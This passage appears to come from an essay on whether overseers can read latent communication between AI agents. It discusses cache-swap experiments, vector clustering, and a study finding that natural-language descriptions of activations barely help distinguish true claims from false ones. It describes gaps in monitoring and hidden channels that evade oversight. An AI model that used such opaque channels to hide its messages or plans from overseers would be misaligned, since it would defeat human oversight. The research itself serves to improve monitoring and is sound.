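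The results of a swap also depend on the task. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested a system in which the sender passes the receiver its cache, the internal record a model builds as it reads. In one task, the sender read four made-up pairs of names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that contained irrelevant pairs, it was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. When it received the cache from a different question, it gave that question's answer about 64 percent of the time.

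On standard medical questions, the same kind of swap, replacing the cache with one from another question, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7 points. The receiver apparently benefited from having a normal cache, whichever question it came from. An overseer who knew the system could transmit facts might therefore look in these caches for a meaning that played no part in the answers.

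There has been less progress in reading vectors directly. *HyLaT* (2026) describes a system that combines vectors with text. It plots the vectors the agents produced on five sets of questions and finds that they cluster by subject. An observer might therefore guess the general subject of a question from a vector, but would still not know what one agent told the other. The paper also traces which parts of a message each agent attended to, but notes that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

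A language model could also describe in English a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys methods that do this without altering the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) analyzes one such method as a signaling game. The sender network describes an activation in English, and the receiver network tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two networks learn together, and they do better the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

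Denamganaï tested whether these descriptions would let an overseer distinguish true claims from false ones. The receiver network stood in for the overseer, and each description was scored by how closely the network's reconstruction from it matched the real activation. The right description scored higher than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the right description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original scored higher only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result could easily be chance. The test was also easier than an overseer's task, because it used the real activation for comparison.

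The descriptions were therefore enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, but barely helped to decide whether a particular claim about it was true. Denamganaï attributes this to training that never requires a description to rule anything out. Two descriptions that differ in one word lead to nearly the same reconstruction, so the training barely penalizes a false word. An inferentialist would say that such a description looks like an English sentence but lacks much of that sentence's inferential role. Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones.

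The experiment covered one released pair of networks and assumed that their original descriptions were true. All the changed claims were about the conversation, which an overseer could read directly. The experiment did not test claims about what a model is planning, which an overseer would most want to check.
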